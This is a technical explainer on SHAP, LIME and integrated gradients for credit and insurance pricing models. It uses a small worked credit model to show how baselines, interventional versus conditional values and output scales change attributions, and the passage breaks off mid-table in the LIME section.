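# SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients compared with concept-level explanations of model decisions

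## What has to be explained, and in what terms

SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients explain a single output of a machine-learning model, such as the default probability that a bank's model gives for one loan application. Each method produces an input attribution, which is a set of numbers that indicate how much each feature contributed to the output. A feature is one of the model's input variables, such as card utilisation (the share of a card limit in use) or the number of missed payments. Concept-level explanations concern the quantities that a model computes between its features and its output. Concept-level methods aim to find quantities that a person can name, such as how far a borrower's debts strain the household budget, and to test how the output changes when one of them does. Some search an existing model for these quantities, while others have the developer build the model around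 named concepts from the start.

Lenders and insurers need explanations for people with different interests, and the same numbers will seldom serve both an applicant and a validator. An applicant wants to know why the bank refused. A validator, who checks a model's design, performance and limits independently of the team that built it, wants to know whether the model works for defensible reasons.

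### The decisions and the models behind them

A lender that refuses a loan has usually compared an estimate of default risk with a cut-off. Many credit models work in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default, because contributions add up on that scale. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, write that the lender declines when f(x) > c, where f(x) is the estimated log-odds for application x and c is the cut-off. The interest rate on an accepted loan can depend on the same estimate, but without a cut-off. A lender that expects to lose some fraction of the balance on each default adds roughly that fraction times the default probability to the rate, so a small change in the estimate changes the rate only slightly.

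An insurance premium starts from expected claims, which are the expected number of claims times their average cost. Insurers have long estimated both with generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, usually on a logarithmic scale, where each feature multiplies the premium by a factor. A premium is therefore naturally explained as a list of percentages on top of a base price, whereas a refusal is more naturally explained in points short of a pass.

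People are still involved in many of these decisions, but not always in a way that helps explain them to the customer. According to the European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a summary of what 13 banks told it, models supported human decisions on credit, except for some small retail loans. The banks meant different things by a "human in the loop", and in some cases they meant only an employee who explained the decision to the customer on demand. Such an employee can rely only on what the explanation method supplies.

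The oldest kind of model in use is the scorecard. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) traces statistical credit scoring back to Durand's work on instalment loans in 1941, and describes logistic regression as the standard since the 1990s, still not displaced in regulated retail lending. A logistic scorecard sorts each feature into categories and gives every category a "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the ratio of its share among defaulters to its share among non-defaulters. It multiplies that value by a fitted coefficient and adds up the results. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, explain that if a feature enters without categories, a one-unit increase multiplies the odds of default by e^β, where β is its coefficient. The simplicity that makes scorecards clear also makes them rigid.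 Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of 85% utilisation, which has the same weight of evidence in a spotless fifteen-year credit file as in a two-year file with recent arrears.

Gradient-boosted trees remove that restriction. A decision tree is a series of yes/no splits on features (is utilisation above 0.8? are there any missed payments?) that ends in a number. Boosting fits one tree after another, each to the errors of the earlier trees, and the output is the sum of all the trees, often hundreds of them. One tree may split on several features, so the effect of utilisation can depend on payment history, and there is no table of coefficients to show this. The popular XGBoost library supplies importance measures, which record how much a feature improved the fit, how many training cases its splits affected and how often the trees used it. Schwartz and colleagues point out that none of these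 shows whether a higher value of the feature raises or lowers the estimated risk. Boosted trees are therefore commonly paired with SHAP.

That pairing is close to the industry norm. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms in which gradient boosting made up 32% of AI use cases, far more than any other model type, and 64% of firms used Shapley-based explanations. Gradient boosting is popular partly because it is accurate. *A Model Fusion Approach for Enhancing Credit Approval Decision Making* (2026) cites a comparison on three credit datasets in which boosting generally ranked borrowers better than deep neural networks and needed less computation, although the networks were competitive in some cases. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) also treats boosted trees as a strong default for lenders'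 tabular data.

A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the numbers in the layer before and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The numbers in the middle layers are the network's internal representation of the case. Most methods for finding concepts inside a trained model need such a representation. A boosted ensemble does not have one in this sense, because every tree works directly from the features and no tree takes another's output as its input. This currently limits where those methods can be used. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that among the same 13 banks, tree-based models were the main choice for credit scoring and neural networks were used mainly for fraud detection. The sample is small and they warn against generalising from it, but it agrees with the UK figures.

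Language models are also neural networks, and their input is text, such as a letter that accompanies an application, a loan officer's notes or a company's annual report. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers on their use. In some of the systems it describes, a model such as BERT turns the text into a risk indicator, which a tree model then uses alongside the ordinary features. An input attribution for the tree model can assign the indicator a large share of the decision without showing what in the text produced the indicator.

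Outside research papers, language models are common in financial firms but, for now, rarely decide who gets a loan. No bank in the ECB workshops used generative AI for credit scoring, and the banks cited development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that generative AI accounted for 56% of the AI systems in the UK regulators' latest survey, but fewer than 10% of respondents expected AI agents to take high-impact decisions such as approving customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the survey's detailed findings mostly rest on 105 full responses and describe only the firms that took part.

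### Three questions under one word

Someone who asks for an explanation of a model's decision may want to know which inputs affected the output, what the model computed to produce it, or what would happen if something changed.

Applicants most often want to know which inputs moved the output, and in several jurisdictions the law requires the lender to give them reasons. An input attribution answers the applicant's question. In the credit case, it might show that two missed payments added 0.9 to the log-odds and a long credit history took off 0.3. These numbers are always measured against a reference case or set of cases, called the baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the answer. Sudjianto and Burakov show this with a simulated applicant who has a recent serious delinquency and uses 53% of her revolving credit. With her record and the model held fixed, the delinquency accounts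 for the largest part of her score gap when she is compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, but revolving credit use accounts for the largest part when the baseline is passing applicants with payment histories more like her own, whose average utilisation is 27%.

Validators and developers are more concerned with what the model computes between input and output. A validator may want to know whether a network combines several debt measures into something like overall strain, or whether it has built a proxy for ethnicity from postcode and shopping habits. The answer has to be in terms of concepts, which are properties that a person can name but that may not correspond to any single feature. For example, a language model may process a letter from one applicant whose employer has cut her hours and a letter from another who has moved back in with his parents until work picks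 up. Both letters indicate falling income, though they share hardly any words, and a developer can ask whether the network's internal representations of them have something in common.

Banks do not always distinguish between explaining how a model reaches a decision and explaining which inputs influenced it. Most banks in the ECB workshops said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, and they mentioned expert review of parameters, monitoring and measures of each input's contribution. Some could explain an output by specific risk drivers but could not describe the decision process in detail. The ECB also found that the banks did not agree on what explainability means. It did not assess the banks' accounts, and a bank that equates explanation with a list of drivers will naturally call its model explainable.

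Everyone involved asks what would happen if something changed. The applicant asks whether paying off half the card balance would get the loan approved. A supervisor asks how many more refusals a rise in debt burdens would bring, and a developer asks whether the model would behave differently without some internal quantity that looks suspicious. There are two ways to test such a change. An input intervention changes a feature and runs the model again, for example with utilisation at 0.4 instead of 0.9. An internal intervention leaves the application unchanged and alters the internal representation while the model runs, for example by setting to zero the quantity that seems to encode falling income.

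Both interventions show how the model responds, but they don't establish what would happen to the borrower, who may be no less likely to default after moving a card balance to a loan that the bureau does not record. They also don't measure the information that a feature carries about default. Sudjianto and Burakov illustrate the difference with applicants whose default probability is 10% based on everything except their revolving credit and 20% once the lender also takes that into account. The odds rise by a factor of 2.25, an increase of 0.81 in log-odds. That increase measures what the lender learned from the revolving credit data, not the effect of lowering the balance.

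Supervisors tend to ask all of these questions about a whole portfolio. *Machine learning explainability in finance*, a Bank of England study of mortgage defaults, found sensible main drivers, including the loan-to-value ratio and the current interest rate, but the explanations differed a good deal between groups of loans. A single ranking of drivers for the whole portfolio would have hidden those differences. *Audience-Dependent Explanations for AI-Based Risk Management Tools* argues more generally that researchers have developed more and more explanation methods without matching them to the people who need them.

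### A credit model small enough to work by hand

The differences are easier to see in a model whose workings are fully known. Suppose a lender estimates the log-odds of default as

f = −3 + 4s + m, where s = max(0, u + d − 1).

Here u is card utilisation, d is the debt-to-income ratio and m is the number of missed payments. "Repayment strain", s, is zero until u + d exceeds 1, then rises one for one with that sum. The log-odds f correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The applicant to explain and the baseline applicant are as follows.

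| | Applicant | Baseline applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation, u | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Debt-to-income ratio, d | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Missed payments, m | 1 | 0 |
| Repayment strain, s | 0.5 | 0 |
| Log-odds of default, f | 0 | −3 |
| Probability of default | 50% | 4.7% |

For the applicant, u + d − 1 is 0.5, so f = −3 + 2 + 1 = 0. For the baseline applicant, u + d is only 0.6, so strain is zero and f is −3. A lender with a cut-off between 4.7% and 50% refuses the applicant and accepts the baseline applicant. Their scores differ by 3 in log-odds, and an attribution that accounts for the whole difference has to divide that 3 among u, d and m.

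Repayment strain (s) is a concept that the model computes, but no feature records it. The lender's data have columns for utilisation (u), the debt ratio (d) and missed payments, and neither u nor d is a substitute for s. Someone with u = 0.9 and d = 0.1 has the same utilisation as the applicant but no strain, while someone with u = 0.7 and d = 0.8 differs from the applicant on both features but has the same strain, 0.5.

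Where s is represented depends on the type of model. In a neural network, it could be a single middle-layer unit, since such units compute functions like max(0, u + d − 1). The internal representation would then contain the number 0.5 for this applicant. A scorecard on u, d and m could reproduce the formula only if its developer had thought of strain and added it as a column. Boosted trees could approximate the formula closely, but because they split on one feature at a time, they would need many small steps to follow the slanting boundary u + d = 1, and strain would be spread over all of them. An explainable boosting machine, which Schwartz and colleagues recommend for credit, adds up separate curves for single features and surfaces for pairs, so it could hold 4s as one surface over u and d. In practice the validator does not have the formula, and even a unit that computes s exactly is not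 labelled "repayment strain".

Lowering the applicant's utilisation, an input, from 0.9 to 0.7 and rerunning the model gives s = 0.3, f = −0.8 and a default probability of 31%. At a utilisation of 0.4, strain reaches zero, f is −2 and the probability is 11.9%, and paying the card down further changes nothing. The internal intervention sets s to zero directly and leaves u at 0.9 and d at 0.6. This also gives f = −2 and 11.9%, but corresponds to no particular change in the applicant's record, because a utilisation of 0.4, a debt ratio of 0.1 or a smaller reduction in both would each remove the strain.

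## Calculating SHAP values for a credit or pricing model

The applicant's score exceeds the baseline applicant's by 3 in log-odds. Missed payments account for 1 of that, because m enters the formula on its own. The other 2 come from repayment strain, which depends on utilisation and the debt ratio together, so it is less clear how to divide them between the two features. Raising utilisation from 0.3 to 0.9 adds 0.8 to the log-odds if the debt ratio is still 0.3, but 2 if the debt ratio has already risen to 0.6. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, averages each feature's effect over the possible orders in which the features could change. Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

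### From a game to a model

In Shapley's game, n players can form coalitions, and a function v gives the amount v(S) that a coalition S can earn without the other players. Player i receives

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the amount that i adds by joining S. The fraction is the share of all n! orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. So φ_i, the Shapley value of player i, is the average amount that i adds over all orders.

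In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied this formula to machine-learning models, with the features as players and the model's output as the proceeds. The formula requires outputs for applications with some features missing, but a credit model cannot score an application without a debt ratio, so someone has to decide what value to assign to an incomplete application. The simplest rule is to fill the gaps with the baseline applicant's values, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. This rule gives the following results for the credit model.

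| Features taken from the applicant | Strain | Log-odds | Rise over the baseline, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| u | 0.2 | −2.2 | 0.8 |
| d | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| m | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| u and d | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| u and m | 0.2 | −1.2 | 1.8 |
| d and m | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| u, d and m | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

Three features can change in six orders. Utilisation adds 0.8 in the three orders where it changes before the debt ratio and 2 in the three where it changes after, so its SHAP value is the average, 1.4. The debt ratio adds nothing if it changes before utilisation and 1.2 if it changes after, which averages to 0.6. Missed payments add 1 in every order, so their value is 1. The three SHAP values sum to 3.

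Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole difference in output, here 3.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same value. If the applicant had u = d = 0.75, each of the two would receive 1.0.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: the values for the sum of two models are the sums of the values for each model. An analyst can therefore explain a boosted ensemble one tree at a time and add up the results.

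Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different list (local accuracy, missingness and consistency) and claimed that these made symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi reject this with a counterexample, an attribution method that always adds the features in the same order. In the credit model, the order u, d, m would give 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0. These values also sum to 3, and an unused feature would still get zero, but the values depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

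Critics find additivity the hardest axiom to justify. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) accept that it suits models that are sums, but find it uninformative for others. Their example is a model that multiplies together independent features that each average zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one is far from its average and another is close to it. The credit model has a milder form of this problem, because strain's contribution of 2 belongs to a pair of features and the split into 1.4 and 0.6 is a convention.

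### The effect of the baseline

Sudjianto and Burakov's example of the delinquent borrower showed that the choice of comparison group can change the main reason for a score. The same thing can happen in the credit model. Suppose the reference applicant has u = 0.8, d = 0.3 and m = 0. Her strain is 0.1, her log-odds are −2.6 and her default probability is 6.9%, so a lender with a cut-off of 10% would accept her too. Measured against her, the refused applicant's utilisation contributes 0.4 (four times the difference of 0.1), his debt ratio contributes 1.2 and his missed payments still contribute 1.0. His debt ratio has gone from the least important feature to the most important, although neither the model nor his application has changed.

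| Baseline | Baseline log-odds | Utilisation | Debt ratio | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.3, d = 0.3, m = 0 | −3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| u = 0.8, d = 0.3, m = 0 | −2.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| both of the above, averaged | −2.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| u = 0, d = 0, m = 0 | −3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| u = 0.3, d = 0.3, m = 1 | −2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

An all-zeros baseline is easy to program. It has the same log-odds as the original baseline applicant, −3, but it gives all three features equal SHAP values, because utilisation and the debt ratio produce strain only when both are nonzero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against all-zeros baselines because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. In a credit file, zero utilisation may mean that a customer never borrows on her card or that she has no card.

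Many methods measure from the model's average output over a set of past applicants, often called the background data, instead of from one chosen applicant. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes this as more intuitive than a single reference input, which can be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues object that there may be no real case with the average output, so it may not be what anyone expected. An average can also hide disagreement between reference applicants. Measuring from each of the two accepted applicants in the table ranks utilisation and the debt ratio in opposite orders, but a background made up of both gives a tie at 0.9.

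Sundararajan and Najmi choose the baseline to suit the purpose of the explanation. For a refused applicant, they suggest a baseline that matches him on features he can't change, such as age, so that the whole difference in the prediction is attributed to features he can change. In the last row of the table, the baseline matches the applicant on the missed payment, which the applicant cannot undo. The explanation then leaves out a feature that may have decided the outcome. With a cut-off of 30%, this applicant would have passed without the missed payment, at 26.9%. A lender that must state its actual reasons therefore needs a baseline that differs from the applicant on every feature that could be a reason.

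### What to assume about the absent features

When the background is a set of applicants, there are two common ways to fill in an application's missing features. Interventional values draw them from the background regardless of the known features. If only the applicant's utilisation of 0.9 is known, the calculation pairs it with the debt ratios of all past applicants, including those who barely use their cards. Conditional values draw only on past applicants who resemble the applicant in the known features, so a utilisation of 0.9 is paired with the debt ratios that heavy card users tend to have. Features in credit files are seldom independent, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, point out that the two approaches agree only when features are independent.

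Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how interventional and conditional SHAP values differ using a model that returns its first feature, f = x₁. A second feature, x₂, always equals x₁ in the data, but the model doesn't use it. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so when x₁ = 1 the output exceeds its average by 0.5. Interventional values assign the whole 0.5 to x₁, while conditional values assign 0.25 to each feature because x₂ predicts the output as well as x₁ does.

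When two features are imperfectly correlated, conditional SHAP values only partly even out the credit between them. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with normally distributed features that have a mean of zero, and explain its output when all three equal 1. The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.5, the conditional values are 1, 2.25 and 2.75, and they approach 1, 2.5 and 2.5 as the correlation nears 1.

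The same thing can happen in the credit model. Suppose the lender's file contains a second utilisation figure from another bureau, and the two figures are equal for every real applicant. One version of the model ignores the second figure and another averages the two, so both give every real applicant the same score. Suppose also that the other features are independent and that nearly all past borrowers resemble the baseline applicant, so the SHAP calculation still uses baseline values for the features it leaves out.

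| Values and model | Utilisation | Second utilisation figure | Debt ratio | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, model uses one figure | 1.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Interventional, model averages the figures | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Conditional, either model | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional values on causal grounds. They separate a borrower's true characteristics from the numbers that someone feeds into the algorithm. Only those numbers cause the output, so you can measure the effect of one by setting it and leaving the others as they were. This requires no theory of how debts and card use affect each other in real life. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used interventional ones only as an approximation that was easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues consider the interventional version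 the correct definition, and they wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection to conditional values. An analyst may find no past applicants who match exactly on income, balance and so on, in which case a single known feature identifies the applicant completely. The first feature in each order then gets the entire difference, so across all orders every feature gets an equal share. Using near matches avoids this, but in their tests on a diabetes model the values changed with how close a match had to be. That model used only three of its ten available features, yet the seven unused features still had nonzero conditional values. They worry that an auditor who sees such a value for a forbidden feature would wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

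Chen and colleagues suggest that the behavior behind that complaint could help reveal a proxy for a characteristic that the developer deliberately left out, though they note that a plain correlation analysis could do so as well. In a mortality model for 25,535 people that excluded body mass index, the index still had some importance under conditional values because it is correlated with waist circumference and other features that the model did include. In a credit model, a conditional value for ethnicity would be evidence that the features carry information about ethnicity, but not that the model had ethnicity as an input.

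"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose, and supports this with two experiments. In the credit experiment, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to loans from the lending platform LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by their SHAP values, and then set up to ten of them to the population average, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the predicted log-odds fall when the feature is set to the average. The biological experiment used real gene-expression data with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of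 1,000 genes. Conditional values found more of the 40, because the fitted model had picked some genes from correlated groups and dropped others that mattered as much.

Kumar and colleagues criticise both kinds. Conditional values require much more modelling and depend on which columns the analyst includes. In the table above, the debt ratio's SHAP value rises from 0.6 to 0.8 only because the file has a redundant column, and the two utilisation values add up to 1.2 instead of the original 1.4. This matters for software that adds up the values of several columns after the calculation, as Seldon's TreeSHAP documentation describes for categorical variables spread over several columns.

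Interventional values, however, depend on how the model treats applicants who cannot exist. The 0.67 figures in the table depend partly on the model's score for an applicant whose two utilisation figures are 0.9 and 0.3. A lender's file may contain a card balance, a card limit and the utilisation calculated from them, and replacing only the limit makes the record inconsistent. Nobody trained or tested the model on such records, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

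A lender that has to explain its own model's decision has better reason to use interventional SHAP values, because they assign zero to any feature the model doesn't use. But calculating them can involve impossible applicants, which is a serious objection when features are linked by arithmetic, as utilisation is to balance and limit. An analyst can reduce this problem by treating the three as a single feature, but the group then gets only one value.

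### Causal relations between the features

Interventional values are causal only in a narrow sense, since they treat the inputs as causes of the output but ignore any effect of one feature on another. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses the word "causal" only for values that include those effects. Suppose that a household whose debt ratio rises from 0.3 to 0.6 usually relies more on its cards, which raises its utilisation from 0.3 to 0.7. Changing the debt ratio first now produces a strain of 0.3 and adds 1.2 to the log-odds. The rest of the increase in utilisation, from 0.7 to the applicant's 0.9, adds 0.8. The opposite order gives the same split here, because changing utilisation first adds 0.8 and doesn't affect the debt ratio. The debt ratio therefore gets 1.2 and utilisation 0.8, instead of their interventional values of 0.6 and 1.4.

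Frye and colleagues made a related proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, which keep only the orders in which causes come before their effects and so give up the symmetry axiom. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that a cause which always comes first never gets credit for what it adds once its effect is present. They also criticise methods that trace all credit back to root causes, because these give no credit to the part of a feature that has no cause in the data, such as a household's heavy card use for reasons unrelated to its debts.

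Their own method, DAG-SHAP, starts from a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The players are the arrows instead of the features. The method changes what passes along one arrow while holding the others fixed, and averages over orders of the arrows that respect the graph. They report better results than earlier methods on real and synthetic data, and prove that DAG-SHAP alone satisfies four properties. Two of these properties restate the researchers' objections to the earlier methods, so the proof is weaker support than it may seem. A more basic difficulty is that a lender would need a causal graph of its applicants' finances before it could use the method. If two analysts disagree over whether debts drive card use or card use drives debts, they will report different reasons for the same score.

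### How the software calculates the values

With three features, the full calculation takes eight model runs, but the number of coalitions doubles with each additional feature, so the calculation quickly becomes impractical for a realistic model. Schwartz and colleagues used SHAP to cut an XGBoost credit model to 10 features, a reduction of 88.5%, which implies that it started with 87. Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, while 87 form about 1.5 × 10²⁶.

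KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model because it needs only the model's outputs. It selects a sample of coalitions, fills the gaps in each from the background data, runs the model and averages the outputs. It then fits a weighted linear regression in which each feature is simply present or absent, and the coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. The regression is of the kind that LIME uses, with weights chosen so that the exact solution is the Shapley value. With M features, a coalition of k features has the weight

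(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ],

where C(M, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. The empty and the full coalition have infinite weight, which forces the values to add up to the difference in output. In the credit model, each of the six other coalitions has the weight 1/3, and the regression returns 1.4, 0.6 and 1.0. With 30 features, a coalition of one has the weight 1/30, but a coalition of 15 has less than a billionth. Even so, the cost is considerable. A sample of 2,000 coalitions with 100 background applicants takes 200,000 model runs to explain one decision, and a different sample of coalitions gives slightly different values. Since KernelSHAP fills the gaps without regard to the known features, its results are interventional.

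TreeSHAP works only with decision trees and ensembles of them, but it is exact and much faster. The algorithm in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) passes down each tree once and tracks the proportion of all coalitions that would reach each leaf, instead of running every coalition separately. Its running time grows as TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is around 400,000 elementary steps per applicant, however many features the file contains. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) removes one factor of D without using more memory. Fast TreeSHAP v2 is also faster for large batches, but its memory use grows as 2 to the power of D, which rules it out for deep trees.

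The original algorithm handles absent features with a method called path-dependent. Where a tree splits on a known feature, the calculation follows the applicant's branch. Where it splits on an absent feature, the calculation follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that took each one. Suppose that of 1,000 past applicants, 400 had utilisation above 0.5, and 100 of these also had a debt ratio above 0.4. Of the other 600, 25 had a debt ratio that high. A single tree contributes −0.2 to the log-odds if utilisation is low, 0.2 if only utilisation is high and 1.0 if both are high. Its average contribution is 0.04, and it contributes 1.0 for the applicant in the example, so the SHAP values of utilisation and the debt ratio for this tree add up to 0.96.

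| Way of filling the gaps | Expected output if only u is known | Expected output if only d is known | Value of utilisation | Value of debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Conditional | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Interventional | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

If only the debt ratio is known, the path-dependent calculation starts at the utilisation split and sends 40% of the weight down the high branch, because 40% of all applicants have high utilisation. Among the 125 applicants with a high debt ratio, the share is 80%. If only utilisation is known, the calculation first follows the high-utilisation branch, then weights the debt-ratio split by the shares among heavy card users. So path-dependent values behave like interventional ones for some coalitions and like conditional ones for others, depending on which feature the tree splits on first.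 Kumar and colleagues classify the method as conditional but note that, unlike other conditional methods, it never credits a feature the trees don't use.

Analysts often get path-dependent values without having chosen them. According to the SHAP package's current documentation, the tree explainer by default takes no background data, explains the model's raw output and sets the handling of absent features to "auto". Users can instead specify interventional or path-dependent handling. The interventional calculation needs background data, so a user who supplies only the model cannot get interventional values. The shapiq package uses the path-dependent mode by default and offers the interventional mode as an option. Analysts who want the interventional values that Chen and colleagues recommend for loan applicants must therefore choose a background, and the running time grows with the number of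 background applicants. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions. If a credit model's validation file does not record the background data, the mode and the output scale, its SHAP values are hard to reproduce and harder to interpret.

### Log-odds, probabilities and prices

The raw output of a boosted credit model is usually in log-odds. SHAP can explain the probability of default instead, but its values can't be converted directly from the log-odds values because the relationship between log-odds and probability is nonlinear. In the credit model, a missed payment adds 1 to anyone's log-odds. In probability, it adds 7.2 percentage points for the baseline applicant (from 4.7% to 11.9%) and 23.1 points for someone who already has the applicant's utilisation and debt ratio (from 26.9% to 50%). Repeating the calculation over all eight coalitions gives the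 following result.

| | Utilisation | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values in log-odds | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| SHAP values in percentage points of probability | 20.0 | 11.8 | 13.5 | 45.3 |
| Log-odds values rescaled to the same total | 21.1 | 9.1 | 15.1 | 45.3 |

The ranking stays the same here, but the debt ratio's share rises from 20% to 26%. In Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer module*, the "probability" option only approximately scales the log-odds values to probabilities. The last row of the table shows the simplest such approximation, proportional scaling, which understates the debt ratio's contribution by nearly 3 points.

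The average output also needs care when converted from log-odds to a probability. If half the background applicants have log-odds of −5 and half have −1, the average is −3, which corresponds to a default probability of 4.7%. Their average default probability, however, is 13.8%. In this example, a report that converts the average log-odds to a probability and presents it as the portfolio's default rate understates that rate by a factor of about three.

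Log-odds are the natural scale for explaining a refusal, because the lender can set its cut-off on that scale and the credit model's terms stay separate. A loan rate that includes expected losses is closer to the probability scale. If the lender loses 40% of the balance on a default, it can multiply the percentage points in the table by 0.4 to see how much each feature would add to the rate.

Insurance premiums usually come from models on a logarithmic scale, where SHAP values add up to the logarithm of the price and become multipliers when converted back. Suppose the base premium is 400 and two features have values of +0.20 and −0.10. The premium is 400 × e^0.20 × e^−0.10, or 400 × 1.221 × 0.905 = 442. The insurer can tell the customer that one feature raised the price by 22.1% and the other lowered it by 9.5%, and these percentages are the same in either order. The amounts of money depend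 on the order, since the surcharge adds 89 if the insurer applies it to the base premium but 80 if it applies the discount first. Shapley's method averages over both orders, giving +84 and −42. These amounts would still be different for a customer with another discount, whereas the percentages would not.

Additivity also helps when an insurer models the number of claims and their average cost separately. The insurer multiplies the two predictions to get the expected claim cost, so their logarithms add. If a driver's age contributes 0.15 to the logarithm of claim frequency and 0.05 to the logarithm of average cost, it contributes 0.20 to the logarithm of expected claim cost, provided that both calculations use the same background customers and the same method of filling in missing features. These contributions don't include a fixed policy fee or a minimum premium, which the insurer has to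 apply after the multipliers.

The base of 400 also comes from averaging logarithms, so it is a geometric mean. If the background consisted of two policies priced at 200 and 800, the base would be 400, although the average premium is 500. A customer who pays 442 would see a 10.5% surcharge over the base while paying less than the average premium.

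## Explaining the same decision with LIME and with integrated gradients

SHAP divides up the gap of 3 in log-odds between the refused applicant and the baseline applicant. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) instead describes how the score varies among applications similar to the refused one. Integrated gradients divides up the same gap as SHAP, but moves all the features from the baseline to the applicant together, whereas SHAP changes them one at a time.

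### How LIME fits a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain one output of a complicated model f by fitting a simple model g that imitates f near the case x. The explanation is the g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which can rule out any g that uses more than K features. If g is linear, the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over a set of samples z:

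L = Σ π_x(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]², where π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D is a distance between the case and the sample, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance. The simple model uses z′, a simplified description of the sample. For a letter, z′ may record only which of the original words remain, even if f works with long vectors of numbers.

In practice, the calculation has four steps:

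1. The software generates altered versions of the case, 5,000 of them in Ribeiro and colleagues' timing test.
2. It runs the model on each one.
3. It weights each result by its closeness to the case.
4. It selects K features with the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and fits a weighted linear regression on those features. The coefficients are the explanation.

LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any model. It is also good at exposing crude faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A lender might similarly discover that a model that reads application letters relies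 on a branch's letterhead.

In the credit model, every application very close to the refused applicant's has some repayment strain, so the formula there reduces to f = −7 + 4u + 4d + m. LIME with a narrow enough kernel therefore returns slopes of 4 for utilisation, 4 for the debt ratio and 1 for missed payments. These are rates of change, so a rise of 0.01 in utilisation adds 0.04 to the log-odds. They don't sum to the score difference of 3. Multiplying each slope by the applicant's distance from the baseline gives 2.4, 1.2 and 1.0. The total of 4.6 is still too high because the slopes of 4 don't apply to the first part of the path from the baseline, where strain is zero.

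The slopes also change with the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose an analyst holds the debt ratio at 0.6 and missed payments at 1 and varies only utilisation. The log-odds stay at −2 until utilisation reaches 0.4 and then rise by 4 per unit, so a straight line can't fit both parts. The table shows unweighted fits to evenly spaced samples, where the sampling range sets the neighbourhood size in place of the kernel width.

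| Range of utilisation sampled | Fitted slope | Line's log-odds for the applicant (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
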